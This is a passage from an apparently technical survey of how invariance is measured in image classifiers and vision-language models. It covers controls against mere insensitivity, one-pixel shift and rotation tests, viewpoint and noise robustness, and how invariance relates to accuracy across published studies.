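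Only some published error bars describe this uncertainty. Gruver and colleagues give standard errors over pictures. In their experiments with digits, Kvinge and colleagues give intervals over 10 networks trained from different random starting weights, which show how much invariance varies between training runs. Someone testing a single finished classifier needs the interval over pictures.

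## Checking that the classifier is not merely insensitive

A classifier that labels every picture "dog" with confidence 1 has learned nothing about dogs, yet it gets the best possible score on nearly every measure of invariance. Its flip rate, divergences, logit distance and Lie derivative are all 0, its worst-case robustness and mean EI are both 1, and a search for the smallest transformation that changes its prediction finds none.

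Checking predictions against labels exposes this classifier immediately. With ten equally common classes, its Gi-score is 0.9, where 1 is the worst possible. A tester without labels needs another kind of control, as does anyone studying features, because features have no right answer to compare with. Even when a classifier is accurate, a low flip rate may come partly from a weak response to every small change.

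The usual check is to compare how much the classifier responds to a label-preserving transformation with how much it responds to some other change, such as a different object or added noise. If it responds just as little to the other change, the test has detected insensitivity.

### Firing rates of single units

Goodfellow and colleagues built this comparison into a score for single units. They say that a unit fires when its response exceeds a threshold, and they measure two firing rates. The global rate G is the share of random inputs for which the unit fires. For the local rate L, they take the set Z of inputs that activate the unit most strongly, make a set T(z) of slightly transformed versions of each, and compute

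L = (1/|Z|) Σ_z (1/|T(z)|) Σ_x fire(x),

where x runs over T(z) and fire(x) is 1 if the unit fires and 0 if it doesn't. The invariance score is

S = L / G.

A unit that always fires has L = G = 1 and scores only 1. To make units comparable, the researchers set each threshold so that the unit fires for as close as possible to 1% of random inputs. The highest possible score is then 1/0.01 = 100, and a score of 20 means that the unit keeps firing for about 20% of the transformed versions.

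The tests used two kinds of input, striped patterns that were shifted or turned and video filmed at 60 frames per second. For the video, the transformed versions of a patch were the same part of the frame up to five frames earlier or later. Using video made it possible to test rotation in depth, which software can't apply to a single photograph.

Their networks learned from unlabeled outdoor photographs. In stacked autoencoders, where each layer learns to reconstruct its own input, the score rose with depth over three layers. The rise was small, but when the researchers retrained the best network of each depth 100 times, they found it was far too consistent to be chance. Deeper networks lost a little invariance to shifts and gained more invariance to rotation. In single-layer networks, settings that kept the weights small and most units inactive made a bigger difference, raising the score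 from 25.9 to 32.4.

Depth helped much more in a convolutional deep belief network, an early design whose pooling units tolerate small shifts:

| Test | Score in layer 1 | Score in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes, shifted | 68.7 | 95.3 |
| Stripes, turned | 52.3 | 77.8 |
| Video, shifts | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| Video, rotation in depth | 10.7 | 19.3 |

The largest relative gain, about 80%, was for rotation in depth. Some of the gain may come from the size of each unit's receptive field, which is 11 by 11 pixels in the first layer and 31 by 31 in the second. The same movement shifts the content by a smaller share of the larger field.

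A high score shows that a unit is selective, but not that it is selective for a class. Goodfellow and colleagues also checked how much their units revealed about the object categories in a labelled photo collection, and none of the networks did well.

The same ratio works for a predicted class. Let G be the share of all pictures that the classifier labels "dog", and let L be the share of those pictures' transformed versions that keep the label. If a tenth of the pictures show dogs, a perfect classifier has a ratio L/G of 1/0.1 = 10. A classifier that labels 80% of all pictures "dog" and keeps that label for 96% of their transformed versions has a ratio of only 0.96/0.80 = 1.2, although its 4% flip rate on those pictures looks good.

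### Two views of one object, or of two

Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training*, compare views of the same object with views of different objects. They measure how alike two lists of features a and b are by cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other. Invariance I is the average similarity between the standard view of an object and a transformed view of the same object. Uniformity U is the average similarity between the standard view of one object and a transformed view of another. The adjusted score is

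(I − U) / (1 − U).

The adjusted score is 0 if a transformed view is no more similar to the original object than to a different one. Suppose one network has I = 0.98 and U = 0.97, and another has I = 0.90 and U = 0.20. The first looks more invariant judged by I alone, but its adjusted score is 0.33, compared with 0.88 for the second.

Biscione and Bowers found this insensitivity in an untrained VGG11, a convolutional network. Its features hardly changed when the researchers transformed an object, so the invariance score I was high. But the features also hardly changed from one object to another, and the correction removed the apparent invariance.

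I and U are worth reporting along with the adjusted score. When U is close to 1, the formula divides by a very small number, which magnifies sampling errors. With I = 0.992 and U = 0.990 the score is 0.20, but if U is really 0.991 the score is 0.11. The separate values also show how a network fails. Most networks trained only on untransformed objects had low I and low U, meaning that they separated different objects but also different views of the same object. In a few cases both values were fairly high, because the networks gave similar features to all kinds of transformed objects. Biscione and Bowers remark that, to such a network, a car turned by 90 degrees could resemble a horse turned by 5.

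Their main experiment tested whether networks can be invariant for objects that were not in their training data. They trained seven convolutional networks on rendered objects from 10 classes, such as buses and knives, with 250 objects per class. For each network, they transformed the objects in one way, by changing the position, rotation, size, brightness, contrast or viewpoint. They tested the networks on 10 other classes, including chairs and guitars.

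The networks had high adjusted scores on the new classes for the transformation they had trained on. In a second test, the researchers used feature similarity to pick out the target object from five candidates, all randomly transformed. Guessing or using constant features would give 20% accuracy. The networks reached about 90% for every transformation except changes of viewpoint, where they reached about 70%, or about 60% with photographs of real objects. Training on as few as five objects per class was enough.

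General insensitivity would not explain these results. A classifier that had become less sensitive to everything would have failed the matching test, and it would probably have improved on every transformation. Instead, training on rotation helped only with rotation. The one exception was brightness and contrast, where training on either also helped with the other.

The researchers also trained a network to judge whether two pictures show the same object. Half of the test pairs showed the same object, so a network that always answered "no" would score 50%. On new classes, the network was right for 83% of pairs with different viewpoints and at least 95% of pairs for each of the other transformations. Versions trained without transformations scored about 50%.

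These findings make invariance weaker evidence that a classifier has learned a class. The networks recognised turned guitars as the same guitar without having a class for guitars, so they must have learned something about rotation that applies to many objects. If a classifier trained on rotated pictures keeps its prediction for a rotated guitar, it may be using that general ability. These results concern features, however, and Biscione and Bowers warn that retraining such a network to classify new objects can destroy the invariance.

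Cosine similarity ignores the length of the feature vector, which can change when a picture gets brighter. Biscione and Bowers prefer it for this reason, but the length also affects the classifying layer's output. Doubling all the features roughly doubles the logits and so changes the confidence, while the cosine similarity stays at 1. The same networks had lower scores with Euclidean distance, which takes length into account.

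Dosovitskiy, Fischer and colleagues (2014), in *Discriminative Unsupervised Feature Learning with Exemplar Convolutional Neural Networks*, use a different correction. They plot the distance between the original and transformed features against the strength of the transformation, then divide the whole curve by its highest value, because otherwise a constant feature would count as perfectly invariant. This removes differences of scale but doesn't check whether the features separate one object from another, so they also train a simple classifier on the features of untransformed pictures and measure its accuracy on transformed ones. A classifier given constant features would do no better than guessing. The test also showed a drawback of invariance, as training with very strong changes of contrast seemed to lower accuracy. They suggest this may be because contrast itself is useful information.

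### Untrained networks

Kvinge and colleagues compared three kinds of network, with ten networks of each kind:

- ordinary convolutional networks trained with random rotations;
- networks with built-in equivariance to eight rotations, in steps of 45 degrees;
- ordinary convolutional networks with random weights and no training.

The training pictures came from rotated MNIST, a set of handwritten digits turned by random angles, with the 9s left out. Both kinds of trained classifier classified over 98% of new digits correctly. For the invariance test, the researchers turned each picture to eight angles and blacked out everything outside a central circle. They also used pictures unlike the training data, including digits with six levels of noise, blurred digits, digits with inverted brightness, handwritten characters from another collection and greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs.

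In this experiment, untrained networks had the most invariant probabilities but by far the least invariant features. The networks with built-in equivariance had the second most invariant probabilities.

The researchers divide the measure for features by the typical distance between the features of different pictures. Without this step, doubling every feature and halving the weights of the classifying layer would make the features look less invariant, although the classifier's outputs would stay the same. The researchers don't make this correction for probabilities, so a network that gives every picture nearly the same probabilities scores very well.

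An untrained network can appear invariant because its output barely changes with its input. Suppose that its nine logits always lie between −0.05 and 0.05. Softmax then gives every class a probability between 0.10 and 0.12, whatever the picture shows. Kvinge and colleagues suspect that this kind of insensitivity explains their result for untrained networks, and that it may also explain the apparent invariance of trained networks on very unfamiliar pictures. Unfamiliar pictures can show whether invariance extends beyond the training data only if the classifier still responds to the differences between them.

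The choice of divisor can also change a ranking. When the researchers used cosine similarity without dividing, the networks with built-in equivariance kept the versions of a digit closer together than the ordinary trained networks did. After division, the ordinary networks scored better, apparently because they spread different digits further apart.

A classifier that gives nine classes nearly equal probabilities can still have a high flip rate, because tiny changes can decide which class comes first. But an untrained network can also put every input in the same class. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, prove that a network's structure can cause this before training, even without any bias in the data. Whether it happens depends partly on data preparation, the activation functions, max-pooling and the number of layers. An untrained copy of a classifier can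 therefore have a flip rate of zero, which no trained classifier can beat. The untrained copy's flip rate means little unless the tester also reports how many pictures it puts in its most common class.

Anyone testing an untrained copy should also check its batch normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers inside a network by their mean and spread. After training, these layers use a stored mean and spread. In a new network the stored values are still 0 and 1, so the layers do nothing and the picture's signal can fade in a deep network. Petrini and colleagues therefore let the layers use the mean and spread of the current batch of pictures. A picture's output then depends on the rest of its batch, so it makes sense to put the originals and their transformed versions in the same batch.

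### Noise of the same size

A smooth deformation and random noise can change a picture's pixels by the same total amount. If a classifier responds much less to the deformation, its stability is not just a weak response to small changes. Petrini and colleagues measure this with relative stability,

R = ⟨‖f(τx) − f(x)‖²⟩ / ⟨‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖²⟩,

where f is the network's output, τx is the picture x after a random deformation of about one pixel, and η is noise in a random direction with the average length of τx − x. The angle brackets stand for the median over test pictures and random draws, although the mean leads to the same conclusions. R is 1 if the network is equally sensitive to both changes, and smaller if it is less sensitive to deformations.

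To see what the ratio adds, suppose that an output is au + bv, where u matters to the class and v does not, and that a deformation changes only v, by 1. The squared response to the deformation is b². The average squared response to noise of length 1 in a random direction in the plane of u and v is (a² + b²)/2.

| Output | Response to deformation | Response to noise | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| u + 0.1v | 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.02 |
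| 0.1u + 0.1v | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

A classifier's output can be stable under a deformation in direction v because it is insensitive to v in particular, or because it responds weakly to every change in the input. Training for invariance can produce either, and the response to the deformation alone can't distinguish them.

Before training, R was close to 1 for all the modern designs (as of 2021) that Petrini and colleagues examined, so untrained networks fail this control. After training, R was generally between 0.01 and 0.1 for these designs, but it rose above 1 in a simpler network without convolutions. In LeNet, a small convolutional network from 1989, R fell only to about 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and stayed above 1 on the other datasets.

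The researchers then trained 15 designs on CIFAR-10 and compared R with the share of test pictures that each got wrong. The correlation between the logarithms of the two was 0.97, and the points roughly followed

test error ≈ 0.2 √R.

An R of 0.01 corresponds to an error of about 2%, and an R of 0.1 to about 6%. These figures come from a fit to one collection, with designs whose errors range from a few per cent to tens of per cent, so the fit doesn't reliably rank two good networks. It also doesn't show that lowering R would lower the error.

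R can fall because a network responds less to deformations or because it responds more to noise. Petrini and colleagues separate these effects by writing R = D/G, where D is the squared response to deformations and G is the squared response to noise, each divided by the typical squared difference between the outputs for two different test pictures. (This G is unrelated to the global firing rate.) They found that training on more pictures always raised G, making networks more sensitive to noise, but raised D in some networks and lowered it in others. R followed the test error much more closely than either D or G alone.

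This goes against the idea that a good classifier responds little to all small changes. Petrini and colleagues suggest that accurate networks need steep changes in output near the borders between classes, which makes them sensitive to noise. If a network is insensitive to deformations, it has to separate otherwise similar pictures of different classes by changing its output steeply along the few directions that matter. It can then apply the same border to other pictures. This explanation fits their simple mathematical model, but it remains an interpretation for real photographs.

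Low values of R could also result from training on transformed pictures. To check this, Petrini and colleagues trained ResNets with no augmentation, with random shifts, or with random deformations. Augmentation had only a small effect on R, and training on deformations lowered it, as expected. Most of the relative stability therefore did not come from augmentation.

### Two classifiers with the same flip rate

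Matched noise also works with predicted classes. Suppose that a tester turns 1,000 pictures by 10 degrees. For each picture, the tester measures the length of the change, ‖gx − x‖, and adds random noise of exactly that length to the original. Two invented classifiers, V and W, give these results:

| | V | W |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that flip after rotation | 50 | 50 |
| Predictions that flip after noise | 50 | 300 |
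| Ratio | 1.0 | 0.17 |

If the two kinds of flip are independent, the 95% interval for the ratio is about 0.7 to 1.5 for V and 0.13 to 0.22 for W. The intervals do not overlap, so sampling error does not explain the difference.

W's results support the claim that it tolerates rotation in particular, since other changes of the same length often alter its predictions. V's results support only the claim that small changes rarely alter its predictions, whether or not they are rotations.

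This does not make W the better classifier, since its 300 flips after noise include at least 300 errors. V could be classifying both rotated and noisy dogs accurately, or it could be giving almost every image the same label. Testing with noise can't distinguish between these possibilities, because noise preserves the class just as rotation does.

Pairs of pictures from different classes can decide. Let C be the consistency under rotation, here 0.95 for both classifiers. Let A be the share of different-class pairs to which the classifier gives the same label, with one picture of each pair turned. By analogy with Biscione and Bowers's formula, the adjusted consistency is

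(C − A) / (1 − A).

If V gives the same label to 940 of 1,000 such pairs, its adjusted consistency is 0.01/0.06 = 0.17, and its low flip rate comes mostly from giving nearly everything the same label. If V gives the same label to only 30 pairs, its adjusted consistency is 0.92/0.97 = 0.95, so it is stable under both changes and still separates the classes.

Noise matched in length to a rotation still disturbs the picture differently, because it adds fine grain everywhere, whereas rotation mostly changes the picture along its edges. For large rotations, the matching noise can be so strong that the result no longer resembles any photograph, and flips then show little about ordinary sensitivity. Testing with weak noise and scaling up the result is not a safe alternative. In the networks that Petrini and colleagues tested, the squared response grew in proportion to the squared length of the noise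 only up to a length of about 1. Matched noise is therefore most informative for small transformations.

### A minimum set of controls

An invariance result should come with at least three controls:

| Control | What to compute | Sign of insensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs from different classes | A and the adjusted consistency | A near 1, or adjusted consistency near 0 |
| Matched noise | Flip rate after the transformation divided by flip rate after noise | Ratio near 1, together with a high A |
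| Untrained copy | The same quantities for several copies with random weights | The trained classifier does no better |

Pairs from different classes are the most important of the three controls because they directly test whether the classifier responds when it should. This control requires true labels, or at least pairs that a person can see are different. For a constant classifier, A is 1 and the adjusted consistency is 0/0, so the tester should always report A itself. A classifier that uses a shortcut feature will pass this control if the feature separates the classes, as the pixel count would in the stars and moons problem.

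If the noise causes no flips, the ratio is undefined, and the tester should compare changes in the logits instead. The tester should report both flip rates with the ratio, since a classifier that is very fragile under noise can also get a low ratio.

Several untrained copies are better than one because random weights vary. If they match the trained classifier on all these quantities, the result reflects the network's design. This control is impossible with a service that returns only predictions, but the other two need only predicted classes.

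## What tests of trained models have found

Tests since 2018 have found that trained convolutional networks can change their prediction when a picture moves by a single pixel, even though a shift should be the easiest transformation for them to handle. In the 1980s, Fukushima designed the neocognitron, a forerunner of these networks, so that its final response would not depend on where a pattern appeared. Azulay and Weiss write that its output also stayed the same when he resized characters or deformed them slightly.

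### One-pixel shifts

Azulay and Weiss tested six downloaded networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Three came from the PyTorch software package, and their flip rates for a moved crop and for a small photograph in a black frame were given earlier. The other three came from another package, Keras. A flip rate applies to a particular trained network rather than to its design, because two networks of the same design can have different rates. The PyTorch version of ResNet-50 changed its prediction for 6% of photographs under the crop protocol and 20% under the black-frame protocol, while the Keras version did so for 14% and 29%.

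A flip means less if two classes were almost tied, so the researchers also measured how far the probability of the originally predicted class moved. On average it moved by 3 to 6 percentage points under the crop protocol and by 3 to 9 under the black-frame protocol, which suggests that near-ties do not explain all the flips.

They trace the flips to two causes. One is aliasing, which here comes from subsampling without enough smoothing first. Suppose a filter covers a row of seven positions and outputs 1 where it detects a dog's eye and 0 elsewhere. The next layer keeps every second output, starting with the first, and adds them up. An eye at position 3 gives a total of 1, but an eye at position 4 gives 0, so a one-pixel shift changes the result. Blurring the row before subsampling fixes this, unless a later step sets weak responses to zero. The blurred rows below are Azulay and Weiss's own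 example.

| Step | Eye at position 4 | Eye at position 3 | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter responses | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Every second response | 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Responses after blurring | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 16 and 16 |
| Every second blurred response | 0 4 4 0 | 1 6 1 0 | 8 and 8 |
| The same, with values up to 5 set to zero | 0 0 0 0 | 0 6 0 0 | 0 and 6 |

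Real networks subsample many times. By its last layers, InceptionResNetV2 keeps only one position in 60 along each axis, so it should be exactly invariant to only one shift in 3,600. To see where invariance disappears, Azulay and Weiss trained separate classifiers on the features of successive layers. A one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of the predictions made from early layers, and the share grew with depth.

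The other cause is the uniform framing of ImageNet photographs, described earlier. When the researchers varied the size of the photograph inside the black frame, the newer networks changed about 10% of their predictions when the photograph was close to full size and about 30% when it was 100 pixels in size. Aliasing lets a network react to a one-pixel shift, and training suppresses that reaction only for familiar framings.

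Blurring and extra data augmentation only partly reduced networks' sensitivity to shifts. Networks that blur before each subsampling step still changed about 15% of their predictions when a small photograph moved within a black frame, and up to 20% for unfamiliar pictures under the crop protocol. Extra augmentation helped mainly on the kind of picture added to the training data. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on shrunken pictures with black borders became more stable on such pictures but did not learn to ignore shifts in general.

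### Why DINOv2 scores both 97.6% and 62.4%

Some researchers hoped that much larger training sets would solve the problem. Shifman and Weiss tested this in 2024 with models that included DINOv2, which learned its features from unlabelled pictures, and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on two billion pictures with text. They also tested AFC, the network mentioned earlier that is invariant to cyclic shifts by design. They moved the crop by one pixel on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and checked the predicted class and the nearest neighbour, meaning the photograph with the most similar features among 1,300 from the same class.

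| Model | Same label, random shift | Same label, every shift | Same neighbour, random shift | Same neighbour, every shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.5% | 86.5% | 76.0% | 46.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L, a newer convolutional network | 97.9% | 94.4% | 86.3% | 65.6% |
| OpenCLIP | 94.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 57.0% |
| DINOv2 | 97.6% | 93.5% | 84.8% | 62.4% |
| AFC | 99.1% | 97.3% | 96.5% | 89.8% |

ResNet-50's flip rate of 5.5% is close to the 6% that Azulay and Weiss found for the PyTorch version under their crop protocol, so the two studies are roughly comparable. DINOv2 flips less than half as often as ResNet-50. But ConvNeXt-L does slightly better than DINOv2 after ordinary training on ImageNet, so the gain doesn't require a huge training set. OpenCLIP does no better than ResNet-50, which may be partly because the researchers classified its features using the labels of similar pictures instead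 of a trained classifying layer.

DINOv2 scores 97.6% when its label has to stay the same under a random shift, and 93.5% when it has to do so under every shift. When the neighbour has to stay the same instead of the label, the figures are 84.8% for a random shift and 62.4% for every shift.

The neighbour changes more easily because the candidates are so alike. If a terrier's features have a similarity of 0.912 with one photograph and 0.911 with another, a change of 0.002 can swap the two without affecting the label, since both show terriers. Testing every shift gives the neighbour more chances to change. If each of the eight possible one-pixel shifts independently had a 15.2% chance of changing the neighbour, it would stay the same under all eight for only 27% of photographs. The actual figure is 62.4%, so the changes are concentrated in certain photographs. If the random shifts come evenly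 from the eight directions, about three of the eight change the neighbour in an affected photograph.

Every candidate neighbour belongs to the right class, so a changed neighbour is not a classification error. The 62.4% figure is a reason for caution when using DINOv2's features to search for or compare pictures, but it is weak evidence about whether the model has learned what a terrier is. The rate of label changes is more relevant to that question, though a label can stay the same and still be wrong. DINOv2 misclassified about 16% of the photographs but changed its label after only 2.4% of random shifts, so most of its wrong labels stayed the same after a shift.

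Larger shifts change the label more often. With shifts of up to nine pixels, the label stayed the same under every shift for 84% of photographs with DINOv2 and 65% with OpenCLIP. Shifman and Weiss also describe a way to raise these percentages by choosing the crop more consistently. Their test predates DINOv3, which more recent tests of rotation and viewpoint include.

Shifting an image can still change a vision-language model's answer. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, multiple-choice questions about 3,500 pictures, and repeated the test with three other sets of the same size. The model's preferred answer changed for 6.2% of cyclically shifted copies, and for at least one copy of 16.8% of the pictures.

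In the shift test, 694 answers went from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right. The net loss was only 76 correct answers, so accuracy alone would not have shown most of the changes. The model answered just 62% of the questions correctly on the original pictures, so it had many wrong answers that a shift could happen to correct. Larger models answered more questions correctly but were no more stable.

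### Rotations, random and searched

Engstrom and colleagues showed that small rotations and shifts alone can sharply reduce a network's accuracy. They searched for the worst combination for each picture instead of drawing one at random. A survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2018), describes their three methods:

- follow the network's gradients towards a rotation and shift that increase its error;
- try every combination on a grid, which needs no access to the inside of the network;
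- draw several combinations at random and keep the worst.

The survey reports a drop in accuracy of between 34% and 90%, depending on the network and the pictures, even though the networks had trained on rotated and shifted copies. These figures reflect the worst case among many versions of each picture (a grid with 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, for example, contains 775), so they don't show how often a casually tilted photograph causes an error. The networks also predate vision transformers.

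In the more recent test of Qwen3-VL-2B, Wani and colleagues found that rotations not chosen by a search changed 12.2% of the answers, about twice the rate for shifts. Yet 16.6% of pictures had at least one rotation that changed the answer, almost the same share as for shifts. The shares are probably this close because the researchers tried fewer rotations than shifts per picture, so they don't give a fair comparison of the two transformations.

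Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested open vision-language models with 49 kinds of change, most of them at three strengths. On MMBench, a collection of multiple-choice questions about pictures, flipping the pictures top to bottom reduced accuracy more than 39 of 42 other changes did at full strength. They conclude that the models are strongly biased towards upright pictures. That is plausible, but flipping also changes the right answer to questions about what is above or below, so the drop is only an upper limit on the harm.

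*Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2025) tested the layers of CLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3 and an ordinary vision transformer. The tasks were modelled on psychology experiments in which people compare objects seen at different angles, and used pictures of block figures, text and realistic objects. Transformers trained without labels captured the geometry better than those trained with labels, and middle layers did better than final ones. Larger rotations and hidden parts made the tasks harder, as they do for people. A classifier normally uses the final layer, so it may not use information about rotation that is present in earlier layers.

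### Recognising that a picture has been rotated

A model can give a dog the same label at every angle and still fail to detect that one picture is a rotated copy of another. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can detect rotated copies. They showed a model two pictures and asked, "If I rotate the first image, can I get the second image?" The second picture was a rotated copy of the first in half the pairs and a rotated version of something else in the other half, so a model that always answers "no" is right 50% of the time.

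The photographs and sketches showed seven kinds of object, such as dogs and guitars. The Omniglot collection has 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 scripts, some of them rare. The table gives the share of true rotations that each model recognised.

| Model | Photographs | Sketches | Omniglot | Printed English letters | Handwritten English letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 85% | 70% | 53% | 39% |
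| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 73% | 55% | 79% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 55% | 15% | 14% | 5% | 27% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 29% | 6% | 14% | 32% | 12% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2% | 0.2% | 0% |

Qwen3-VL-8B output "no" for every false pair of photographs and almost every true pair, which gave it an accuracy of 50.25%.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on recognising familiar things and lack a sound grasp of geometry. The drop from photographs to sketches supports this, because both tests used rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The drop from photographs to Omniglot is harder to interpret, because the researchers rotated the Omniglot characters by 10 to 90 degrees. GPT-5.2's scores of 99% on photographs and 70% on Omniglot therefore come from tests that used different angles as well as different pictures.

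The results for English letters are also evidence against a simple explanation by familiarity. English letters are far more common in training data than most Omniglot scripts, but GPT-5.2 recognised fewer of their rotations. This is partly because it accepted Omniglot pairs more readily, including 19% of the false ones, compared with 5% for printed letters. The adjusted score used earlier for consistency corrects for this, and it is still higher for Omniglot (0.63) than for printed letters (0.51).

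Some of the failures may come from how the models interpreted the question. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5.2 recognised 85% of rotated Malayalam characters, up from 34%, while its correct rejections fell only from 94% to 91%. Qwen2.5-VL-32B rose from 6% to 51%, but its correct rejections fell from 98% to 66%, which means that much of its gain came from answering "yes" more often.

None of these figures is a flip rate. Qiu and colleagues also asked the same six models to name the object in the rotated pairs. All six were right for every pair of photographs and for 94 to 98% of the pairs of sketches. These scores don't establish invariance, because each pair included the unrotated original, and a model could have named the object from that picture alone. A proper test would show only the rotated picture. These results may not apply to the models OpenAI has released since GPT-5.2.

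### New viewpoints

Recent work on viewpoint has produced several useful test sets but few direct measurements of whether a classifier's label stays the same when the viewpoint changes. Biscione and colleagues ran 15 networks on 9 of the 30 experiments in their MindSet collection. They covered topics such as visual illusions, partly hidden shapes and unusual drawing styles, and left viewpoint for later users to test.

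Saxena and colleagues list ObjectNet, an older collection released in 2019, as a test of changes in both viewpoint and background. Errors on such photographs matter in practice, but they can't be attributed to viewpoint alone.

Rendered objects avoid this problem, but the choice of objects can affect the result. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* excluded objects for which fewer than 10% of the renderings got the right label, as well as objects without one clearly dominant prediction. This left 14,789 of about 46,000 objects. The filter removes objects that no classifier could be expected to name, but also those whose predictions changed most from view to view. A flip rate measured on the remaining objects would probably understate the effect of viewpoint on the whole library.

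*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) measures a related ability. It starts from reference views of a scene and tests how accurately a model's features can be used to mark out objects from other angles. The score is the area where the marked and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover. Scores typically fell as the camera moved away from the reference views. DINOv3, DINOv2, the original DINO and CLIP held up best, while SigLIP2 and TIPS, which like CLIP were trained on pictures with text, became much worse at extreme angles. The effect also depended on the object, and every model scored poorly on guitar stands.

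In *PROGRESSLM* (2026), vision-language models had to judge from pictures how far a task had progressed. Most did substantially worse when the example pictures came from a different camera angle. Prompting the models to reason step by step barely helped the weaker ones. It helped GPT-5 a little when the angles differed, but often worsened its performance when the angle stayed the same.

These results agree with Biscione and Bowers's finding that networks matched rotated and shifted objects more reliably than objects seen from new viewpoints. But outlining an object and judging progress both require exact positions, which a classifier doesn't need, so a drop in either score doesn't establish that the model would have classified the dog as something else.

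### Noise, blur and compression

Current vision-language models tolerate mild noise and compression well on average. Li (2026), in *VTC-AUDIT*, published in October, tested Qwen3.5-9B, LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B and InternVL3.5-8B on 2,000 pictures with one question each. The questions asked about charts, written text, everyday scenes and whether a named object was present. Li changed each picture in four ways, at two strengths each:

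| Change | Milder version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | quality 70 | quality 50 |
| Gaussian noise, as a share of the brightness range | 0.8% | 2% |
| Blur radius | 0.5 pixels | 1 pixel |
| Brightness | 90% of the original | 80% |

No model's overall score, averaged over all the changes, moved by more than 0.65 percentage points. The largest loss on a single task was about 1.5 points, for InternVL on charts. Li inspected 100 pictures per task and found that nearly all could still be answered in the same way. But losses and gains may have cancelled out, as they largely did when Wani and colleagues shifted pictures.

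Stronger or different changes do more damage, and how bad a picture looks to a person is a poor guide to the effect. Saxena and colleagues compared nine models on MMBench. A severe loss of brightness lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while mild glass blur, which scrambles pixels locally as frosted glass does, lowered it by 8.1. Heavy noise and JPEG compression also often had little effect. Resampling and elastic distortion caused the largest losses, up to 34 points. A 34-point loss means a flip rate of at least 34%, because at least that share of the answers must have changed. Larger models were not consistently more robust than smaller ones.

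Saxena and colleagues also asked the questions without any picture, which is a useful check for insensitivity. Molmo2-8B answered 88% of the MMBench questions correctly with the picture and 40% without it. The most damaging change to the picture lowered its accuracy by 34 points, about 70% of what the picture had contributed. On MMMU-Pro, a harder set of questions, Qwen3-VL-4B was right 32% of the time with the picture and 24% without it. Most changes hardly lowered its accuracy there, but the picture had contributed only 7 points to begin with.

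The software around a model can also reduce its invariance. A vision-language model converts a picture into hundreds or thousands of visual tokens, and some systems discard or merge most of them to save computing time. Li tested two such methods, each keeping a quarter of the tokens. He counted only cases in which the full model was right on both the original and the changed picture, and the reduced model was right on the original. The reduced models failed on 5 to 14% of the changed pictures in these cases. When Li forced them to keep tokens from the same positions as in the original picture, they failed on only 2 to 6%. Much of the instability therefore came from choosing different tokens after a small change to the picture. An invariance test of a model that is used with this kind of compression should include the compression.

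*Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) proposes a method for reversing flips in a model's answer caused by changes in exposure, blur and JPEG compression. The method compares the model's internal activity on pictures before and after a flip, finds the directions in which the activity moved, and dampens movement in those directions when the model's confidence is low. It aims to restore the model's answer to the original picture, whether or not that answer was right. If such a method had worked perfectly on the shifts that Wani and colleagues tested, it would have undone 618 corrections along with 694 errors.

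## Whether invariance predicts correct classification

Flip rates would matter little if they were unrelated to accuracy. Some researchers test the relationship by comparing many classifiers to see whether the more invariant ones make fewer errors. Others check whether a single classifier is right more often on pictures where its prediction is stable.

### 150 ImageNet classifiers

Deng and colleagues compared 150 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels. Of these, 100 used no other data, 15 also learned from large collections of unlabelled pictures, and 35 trained first on much larger datasets. The researchers tested the classifiers on eight sets of images: ImageNet's ordinary validation set, three versions of a newer collection made in the same way, and one set each of sketches, artistic renditions, blurred photographs and photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

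For each classifier and test set, the researchers computed the mean EI over the three quarter turns, and a separate EI for removing the colour. They compared both scores with accuracy, rescaled so that differences near 0% and 100% count for more. A Pearson correlation of 1 means that the classifiers lie exactly on a rising straight line, and a Spearman correlation of 1 means that EI and accuracy rank them in the same order.

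| Comparison | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, main test sets | above 0.91 | above 0.87 |
| Colour removed, three test sets | above 0.84 | above 0.82 |
| Both changes, blurred and misclassified photographs | about 0.88 or more | 0.70 to 0.86 |
| Rotation, 90 other networks on CIFAR-10 and two similar sets | above 0.90 | above 0.90 |

These correlations are strong, but they may come partly from differences between groups of classifiers. On the blurred and misclassified photographs, 83 of the 150 classifiers were right less than 20% of the time. Most of the classifiers trained on ImageNet alone were scattered in this low range, and the clear upward trend came from those trained on more data. Large datasets may improve accuracy and invariance separately, in which case the two would rise together even if neither affected the other.

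The researchers also compared ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. Fourteen trained with strong augmentation fell on a straight line relating invariance to accuracy on the validation set and the renditions, but not on the misclassified photographs. Three trained on more data fell on the line in all three sets. The misclassified photographs are ones that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so similar networks may be less accurate on them however invariant the networks are. Even so, the exception shows that a change in training can alter invariance and accuracy by different amounts.

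### The part played by confidence

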